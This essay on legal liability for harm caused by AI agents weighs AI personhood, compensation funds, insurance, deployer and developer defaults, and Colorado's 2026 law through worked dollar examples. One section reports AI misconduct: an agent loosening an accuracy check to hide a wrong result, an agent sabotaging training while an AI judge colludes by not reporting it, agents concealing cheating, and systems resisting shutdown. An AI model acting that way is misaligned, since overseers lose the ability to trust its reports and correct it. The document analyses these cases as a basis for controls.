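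Personhood could also cost the photographers money when the shop was careless. Suppose only the shop is at fault under today's rules and owes the full $400,000. If the law accepted the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada and treated the agent as a legal person, the jury could assign 70% of the fault to the agent and 30% to the shop. Under several liability, the shop would owe only $120,000. The agent would owe $280,000 but have only $50,000, leaving the photographers $230,000 short.

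According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, one of the reasons the Law Commission gives for granting AI legal personality is that separating developers from liability might encourage innovation. Bryson and her colleagues fear that developers would be separated from liability in this way.

### What a company has behind it

Supporters of AI personhood can reply that limited companies already work this way. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Most countries accept that this leaves some victims unpaid, because it lets people invest in risky businesses. But companies come with safeguards that an AI person would have only if the law required them.

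A minimum capital requirement is the simplest option. It would set the size of the agent's fund, but owners could easily get round it. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split their activity among many poorly funded ones. Suppose a business runs ten agents as a single legal person with $500,000. A victim who loses $400,000 can recover the full amount. If each agent is instead a separate legal person with $50,000, the business has still set aside $500,000, but the victim can collect only $50,000.

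A New York taxi owner did something similar with ordinary companies, splitting his fleet among ten of them, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs.

Compulsory insurance would be more useful, because a policy that covers $400,000 costs far less than locking up $400,000. The agent has no income of its own, so the shop would pay the premiums. It is unclear whether insurers would sell such policies at a reasonable price. Zucca also points out that many AI entities run on the same model, so a single defect can cause losses at all of them at once, whereas insurance works best when losses are independent.

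The last safeguard is the liability of the people behind the company. An employee who injures somebody by driving a company van carelessly is personally liable. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and make a company's owners pay, but Bryson and her colleagues cite a description of this as "rare, severe, and unprincipled", like lightning. An AI person has no human employees whom a victim could hold liable for their own carelessness. The law would therefore have to name a guarantor, presumably the owner, to pay whatever the fund could not.

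With a guarantor or enough insurance, the photographers would be paid in full. But personhood would then add little, as the Commission's experts observed about self-driving cars. The victims would receive the same compensation under a rule that made the owner liable and required the owner to insure. Without a guarantor or enough insurance, personhood would leave them worse off than that rule would.

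### A fund without a person

An AI agent can have its own fund without being a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a Roman precedent. Enslaved people were not legal persons, but a master could set aside a sum, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with. If the slave had acted on the master's direct orders, the master owed the full debt. Otherwise, the master's liability for business connected with the fund was limited to the fund's value.

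Under that rule, the print shop would owe $400,000 if it had ordered the agent to delete the folders, but $50,000 if the agent had done so on its own, so the autonomy defence would save it $350,000. The Roman rule also applied to commercial dealings, where a merchant could ask about the fund before lending. Parliament's 2017 options included a public register showing each robot's fund and the limits of its liability. The register would help someone deciding whether to trade with a robot, but not a pedestrian hit by one.

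Mukherjee and Chang would use an AI agent's observable features, such as its apparent goals and safeguards, as evidence for tracing fault to the people who built and used it. They do not want the agent itself to be granted personhood.

A fund helps victims most if it adds to their right to sue. The photographers would then each receive $12,500 without proving that anyone was careless, and could claim the rest from the shop or the software company. A fund that replaces the right to sue can leave victims worse off. Another of Parliament's options would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund, which would help victims only if the fund were large.

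Pooling makes a large fund cheaper. If 1,000 shops each paid $1,000 for their agents, the pool would hold $1 million and could cover the photographers' whole $400,000 loss. But if a bad update to the shared model caused the same loss at ten shops, claims would total $4 million and each victim would recover a quarter of their loss.

| Arrangement | Who bears the other $350,000 |
|---|---|
| The agent deserves blame, but the law is unchanged | Whoever bears the loss under ordinary rules, which also decide the first $50,000 |
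| The agent is a legal person with limited liability | The photographers |
| The same, but a jury gives a careless shop 30% of the fault under several liability | The shop bears $120,000 and the photographers $230,000 |
| The agent is a legal person and its owner guarantees its debts | The shop |
| The agent is a legal person with insurance for losses above its fund | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
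| A $50,000 fund replaces the right to sue | The photographers |
| A $50,000 fund adds to the right to sue | The shop or the software company if liable, otherwise the photographers |
| 1,000 agents share a $1 million pool | The pool, unless many agents cause losses at once |

### Agents that nobody seems to own

Several of these arrangements work only if a court can find the shop. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on agents that have no identifiable owner. It argues that a society can grant some parts of personhood without the rest, so an AI could owe damages without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it is conscious.

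They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and is still running years after its owner's death. Other agents might rely on it to settle disputes until circumstances change and its decisions begin to do harm. They model their response on maritime law, which has long dealt with powerful machines whose owners are distant or hidden. A court can arrest a ship and, if the owners do not come forward to meet the claim, sell it to pay the victim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

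A simpler rule would require every agent to have a named person or company as its owner. Leibo and colleagues think this would not be enough, partly because the owner could argue that they did not control or foresee what the agent did. That is a weak reason for personhood, since California removed the autonomy defence without making AI a person. Their better reason is that sometimes no owner can be found. An agent whose owner has died should normally belong to the owner's estate, so the hardest cases are probably those where somebody has hidden who controls the agent.

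Suppose the photographers had hired such an agent directly and nobody could find out who was behind it. Today they might have no one to sue. If a court could seize the agent's account, they would share $50,000 and still bear the other $350,000 of their losses. The strongest argument for placing liability on the system itself is that victims would recover something when they might otherwise recover nothing.

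Ships are easier to hold to account than software, because a ship is valuable and cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent might clone itself under a new name, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open a new one. They suggest registering agents under lasting identities, requiring a deposit that an agent forfeits if it breaks the rules, and having the companies that supply models refuse service to sanctioned agents. Refusing service would not stop an agent that runs on a downloaded model. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose AI personhood, also recommend registration.

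All of this might be possible without calling an AI agent a "person". A statute could let courts seize an agent's money and switch the agent off, much as they arrest a ship, without giving it any rights. Leibo and colleagues might accept that, since they care more about which duties are useful than about the label.

### What restrains the agent before it acts

Leibo and colleagues also hope that owning property would make agents behave better. They cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI can be deterred only once it owns something it could lose.

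DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, starts from the same absence of deterrence but rejects AI personhood. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the program finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide that the result is wrong. A scientist tempted to do this knows it could damage their career, but the agent has no career to damage. The laboratory may be held liable afterwards, but that does not explain what would keep the agent from taking the shortcut.

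This is a good objection to relying on damages alone, but a weaker one to holding organisations liable, because an organisation that expects to pay damages has a reason to install controls beforehand. DeBardeleben largely agrees, and says that liability has to lead to controls on the agent before it acts. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it, and risky changes should be reversible. At the print shop, the agent could propose deletions and a separate check could compare them with the list of customers' files. A second AI is not always an independent check. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run and an AI judge declined to report it because it shared the agent's objection to the training.

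Giving the agent something to lose could make matters worse. DeBardeleben writes that most deployed systems have no lasting concern for their own future, and that a system trained to have one might resist being shut down or hide its defects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating even though they had no money of their own at stake. An agent that wanted to keep its $50,000 would have a reason to hide from the photographers what had happened to their pictures. The fund can pay the photographers whether or not the agent cares about losing the money.

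## Choosing a default: prevention, proof and payment

An agent's own fund will rarely cover the whole loss, so lawmakers still have to decide whether the shop or the software company should pay first. They can ask how cheaply each company could have prevented the harm, what evidence it holds, and whether it can pay. The answers often point to different companies.

The question about prevention comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should usually place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, thinks that for AI agents this is often the developer, who controls the design, training data and safety protocols. That seems right for the chatbot's advice about the gas heater, but less convincing for the photographer's pictures, because the shop could have kept a backup whatever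 the developer did.

The shop has evidence of what permissions it gave the agent and what the employee typed, while the developer has the test results, update history and complaints from other customers.

The classic argument for making the manufacturer pay comes from Justice Roger Traynor of California's supreme court in *Escola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle. Nguyen and colleagues quote him as saying that the risk of injury "can be insured by the manufacturer and distributed among the public". A software company with 3,000 customers can add a few dollars to each bill, while a small shop may not survive one large claim. But a bank that deploys an agent could pay as easily as most developers.

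### A $100,000 accident

Suppose an accident costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of happening each year if nobody takes precautions. The deployer can spend $2,000 a year on staff time to restrict the agent's permissions and check its work. The developer can spend $500 a year per customer on better safeguards. The expected yearly loss is the chance of an accident that year multiplied by $100,000.

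| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Yearly chance | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer only | $500 | 7% | $7,000 | $7,500 |
| Deployer only | $2,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | $2,500 | 2% | $2,000 | $4,500 |

Suppose that one of the two companies is strictly liable and that they have no contract about the risk. If the deployer is liable, it spends $2,000 to cut its expected liability by $6,000. The developer owes nothing, so it spends nothing, and the total is $6,000. If the developer is liable, it spends $500 to save $3,000, the deployer spends nothing, and the total is $7,500.

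The deployer default is better here by $1,500 a year, even though the developer's precaution costs only a quarter as much. Lawmakers have to compare what each precaution saves after subtracting its cost, which is $4,000 a year for the deployer's and $2,500 for the developer's.

The ranking reverses if the deployer is poor. Suppose it has only $20,000 to lose, so that a $100,000 claim would bankrupt it. With precautions, it expects to pay $2,800 a year: $2,000 for the precautions and $800 for a 4% chance of losing $20,000. Without them, it has a 10% chance of losing $20,000, so it expects to pay $2,000. It therefore takes no precautions, and the total rises to $10,000, against $7,500 under the developer default. The victim would also collect only a fifth of the loss. Precautions would save the deployer money only if it had more than about $33,300 to lose.

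These figures are invented, and different figures would give a different ranking. But the effect of the deployer's wealth doesn't depend on these particular figures, so a default that suits a bank may be bad for a hardware shop.

### Contracts and recourse

Neither default reaches the lowest total of $4,500, because each gives only one company a reason to act. A contract could give the other company a reason too. Under the deployer default, the deployer's yearly cost would fall from $6,000 to $4,000 if the developer improved its safeguards, so the deployer would pay up to $2,000 for the improvement. The work costs the developer $500, so any price between those amounts would leave both better off. Under the developer default, the developer could offer customers who restrict their agents a discount between $2,000 and $5,000.

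Recourse could have the same effect without a negotiated price. Suppose the deployer pays the victim and can then recover part of the money from a developer that skipped its precautions. With the deployer's precautions in place, the expected loss is $4,000 a year. If the developer expects to repay more than an eighth of that, spending the $500 on precautions is cheaper.

A disclaimer can remove that incentive. With the $480 cap in the hardware shop's contract and a 4% chance of an accident, the provider's expected cost is about $19 a year, so no provider would spend $500 to avoid it.

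Customers also can't see much of what they are buying. A shop can check whether an agent asks before deleting files, but not whether the developer spent another $500 on testing. If two agents look the same, the shop will probably choose the cheaper one. Herbosch adds that developers can't fully inform customers about a system they can't fully predict, so the usual argument that buyers will reward quality is weak for complex agents.

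Unequal bargaining power need not prevent a deal, because a dominant developer could add the safeguards, charge $1,900 for them and still leave the deployer slightly better off. But a developer with thousands of small customers will usually offer them all one standard contract without negotiating.

### When nobody was careless

The example leaves out how much anyone uses the agent. This matters because, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980, a careful company owes nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of a risky activity.

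Suppose both companies take their precautions and the agent does 400 jobs a year. The remaining expected loss of $2,000 comes to $5 a job. If using the agent for a job saves the shop only $3 in wages, it isn't worth the risk. A careful shop that is liable only for negligence will use the agent anyway, because its customers bear the $5 expected loss. A strictly liable shop would give the job to an employee.

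*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule that combines negligence with strict liability. An operator or victim who was careless bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays. *Liability or no liability?* (Parisi) notes that the rule applies even when no defect or malfunction caused the accident. It would therefore cover the Law Commission's example of a household robot that injures an infant although everyone took care.

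In their model, the expected loss is (*wz*/*r*)*pL*. *L* is the cost of an accident, and *p* is its probability, which falls as the operator and the victim take more care. *w* and *z* measure how much the operator and the victim each do, and *r* is what the manufacturer spends on research and updates. The manufacturer minimises its total cost, *r* + (*wz*/*r*)*pL*, by increasing *r* until another dollar saves only a dollar of liability, which happens when *r*² = *wzpL*. This amount is also best for society, because the manufacturer bears the whole remaining loss.

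A careful operator would still use the robot too much. To prevent that, the manufacturer could charge a fee of (*z*/*r*)*pL* for each unit of use, or $5 a job for the print shop. The shop would then stop giving the agent jobs that save it only $3. Guerra and colleagues think this works better than making the operator bear the remaining loss, because a manufacturer can measure use much more easily than an operator can judge quality.

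With a solvent deployer, their rule reaches $4,500. The deployer spends $2,000 to avoid liability for carelessness, and the developer spends $500 because it pays for whatever accidents remain. A deployer with only $20,000 is again the problem, because by skipping its precautions it risks at most $2,000 a year, no more than they cost. The rule therefore gives it no clear reason to take care. If the deployer is careless, the developer owes nothing and the victim collects at most $20,000.

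One possible remedy, which Hay and Spier proposed earlier, is to make the manufacturer pay what an insolvent user cannot. Guerra and colleagues distinguish that proposal from their own rule. Their rule also depends on courts recognising carelessness accurately, and it treats the laboratory and the software company as one manufacturer. Nobody has tried it in practice.

### Letting the victim collect from the deployer first

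If the deployer pays first and then seeks recourse, the argument about design and permissions is between two companies that hold the records. But this adds a second dispute, and the deployer has to cover the $100,000 until it is resolved.

Herbosch would instead let outside victims claim against both companies. He thinks strict liability is too inflexible for deployers and would judge them by how well they could have understood the system. The more a developer discloses about its agent's weaknesses, the more care the deployer would owe. Developers would then have a reason to disclose problems, since disclosure would shift some responsibility to their customers. But they might also send customers long lists of every conceivable danger, so courts would have to ask whether a customer such as a shop could have used the information.

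A deployer-first rule should limit disclaimers and also let the victim sue the developer directly when the deployer cannot pay. The deployer's right of recourse against the developer is of little use to the victim if the deployer is bankrupt and is the only party the victim can sue.

### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado has chosen to divide fault between the companies for one kind of claim. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, covers decisions from 1 January 2027 about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. When an automated system materially influences such a decision and somebody sues for unlawful discrimination under state law, the court must assign each developer and deployer its share of the fault, but the photographer could not use this rule.

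Suppose an employer's hiring system rejects an applicant because of their age, causing a $100,000 loss, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the employer and 40% to the developer. The law creates no new joint and several liability, so if the employer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $40,000 unless existing law allows more. The law also gives courts no new power to assign part of the fault to the applicant, which limits one way the employer and developer could shift blame.

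A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. An employer that buys a tool for scheduling interviews but uses it to rank applicants would normally be solely liable.

The rule on contracts is stricter. A clause is void if it makes one company cover the damages for another's own discriminatory acts or omissions. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, interprets this as a ban on shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. The rule exempts a developer that met its duty to document the system if its customer used the system in an unintended way.

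The ban protects a small employer from a developer that wants to pass on its own share. But it probably also prevents a rich developer from promising to cover a small employer's mistakes, which could have helped victims. Either company may still buy insurance.

Colorado also rejects the autonomy defence for these decisions. Using an automated system "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any liability under state or federal law, whether or not the claim involves discrimination.

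### Joint and several liability for the careless

Nguyen and colleagues take the opposite position on unpaid shares. They suggest joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm. Careless defendants in Nevada and Oregon usually owe only their own shares, but both states already make exceptions of this kind for hazardous-substance spills.

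Suppose the deployer with $20,000 and the developer were both careless, and the jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer. Under several liability, the victim collects $50,000, with $20,000 from the deployer and $30,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects the full $100,000. The proposal would therefore help when jurors shift an AI's share of the fault to a user who can't pay. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't help when jurors shift that share to the victim.

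They also accept that the rule could burden small AI companies, but think stronger incentives to prevent harm would justify that burden. Jurors might also invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the experiment, telling participants about joint and several liability raised the share of answers that put any fault on the deployer by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so the experiment is too small to rule this problem out.

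The next table applies four rules to the $100,000 accident, assuming that courts can tell who was careless and that the developer can always pay.

| Rule | Yearly cost, solvent deployer | Victim collects | Yearly cost, deployer with $20,000 | Victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer strictly liable | $6,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer strictly liable | $7,500 | $100,000 | $7,500 | $100,000 |
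| Careless deployer pays, otherwise the developer | $4,500 | $100,000 | Up to $10,000 | $20,000 if the deployer was careless |
| Careless companies jointly and severally liable | $4,500 | Nothing, because both were careful | $7,500 | $20,000 |

Joint and several liability does little for prevention in this example. Even under several liability, a careless developer with 30% of the fault would expect to pay $3,000 a year, which is already enough reason to spend $500. Once the developer is careful, it owes nothing, so the victim of a poor deployer again collects only $20,000.

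### When the logs are missing

Applying any rule that depends on carelessness requires evidence of it, and companies may prefer that none exists. Suppose a victim with a $100,000 claim has an 80% chance of winning with the AI agent's log and a 30% chance without it. Losing the log then saves the company $50,000 on average. If courts presume against a company that cannot produce its log, and this raises the victim's chance of winning to at least 80%, the company no longer saves money by losing it.

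Haykel suggests a different presumption. If a victim showed that the agent had departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had complied or, where no standard existed, that it had kept reasonable safeguards in place. Haykel also says that AI development lacks clear standards. Until they exist, a presumption based on missing records is easier to apply, and the EU's product rules already include one against defendants that withhold evidence.

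Such a presumption should apply to each company only for the records it controls. It should apply to the shop if the shop switched off or deleted the log, and to the developer if it sold an agent that kept none. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. Developers' records must include version numbers and lists of changes. But these records document compliance with the new law and may not show each thing a system did. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty, and the law gives victims no presumption if the records are missing.

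Guerra and colleagues expect their rule to produce better evidence without needing a presumption. A manufacturer that must pay unless the operator was careless has a strong reason to build in a recorder like an aircraft's black box. This is plausible, but the manufacturer would also choose what the recorder captures. A log that included the employee's every click but nothing about the model's latest update would make it easy to turn the employee into a moral crumple zone. A law on logs should therefore specify their contents, including the model's version, the permissions, the agent's actions and any human approvals.

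### Funds that pay without fault

A no-fault fund avoids most arguments about evidence. The victim has to show only that the harm happened and that the fund covers it. Haykel points to the US vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and to the no-fault car insurance that 12 states use.

Contributions are hard to set because nobody has figures for AI agents comparable to those for vaccine injuries and car crashes. Voluntary funds can also lose their safer members. Suppose half the members run agents with a 2% yearly chance of a $100,000 accident and half run agents with a 10% chance. An equal contribution would be $6,000 a year. The safer members, whose accidents cost only $2,000 a year on average, would leave, and the contribution for the rest would rise to $10,000. Compulsory membership prevents this, but a flat contribution still gives nobody a reason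 to spend money on precautions.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund avoids much of that problem. It can pay victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar AI fund could pay the photographer within weeks, and its lawyers would then argue with the shop and the software company. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow category, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents. Herbosch would also consider using insurance or public money to cover part of the loss when a system benefits many people who don't pay for it.

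### What insurers will cover

Insurance would solve the problem of the deployer with $20,000, but that deployer has little reason to buy it. If insurers charge exactly the expected loss, precautions and full cover cost it $6,000 a year, while having neither costs it $2,000 on average. A law that makes small deployers liable by default would therefore have to make insurance compulsory too. Insurers would also have to check the precautions, because if they charged everyone $10,000, the deployer would save nothing by restricting its agent.

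Businesses are meanwhile losing some of the insurance cover they had. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage to outsiders, and through policies for professional mistakes. Most customers haven't checked their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that there is no standard approach yet. Many policies don't mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the customer to argue after a loss about whether AI is covered.

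In an interview with Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it, and that most companies have not bought a separate AI policy. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price the risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but Haykel also considers the lack of data a serious obstacle.

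New insurers are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the risk that remains. The advantage of monitoring is that the insurer can see whether the customer takes precautions. But $10 million would pay for only 100 accidents of the size in the example, and one faulty update could cause more than 100.

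Coverage will depend heavily on how the exclusions are worded. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. If the print shop's policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI, the shop would want to argue that the photographer lost the pictures because nobody had made a backup, and the insurer would reply that the agent deleted them. If the shop's owner has already told the photographer that the agent did it by itself, the insurer can quote that statement.
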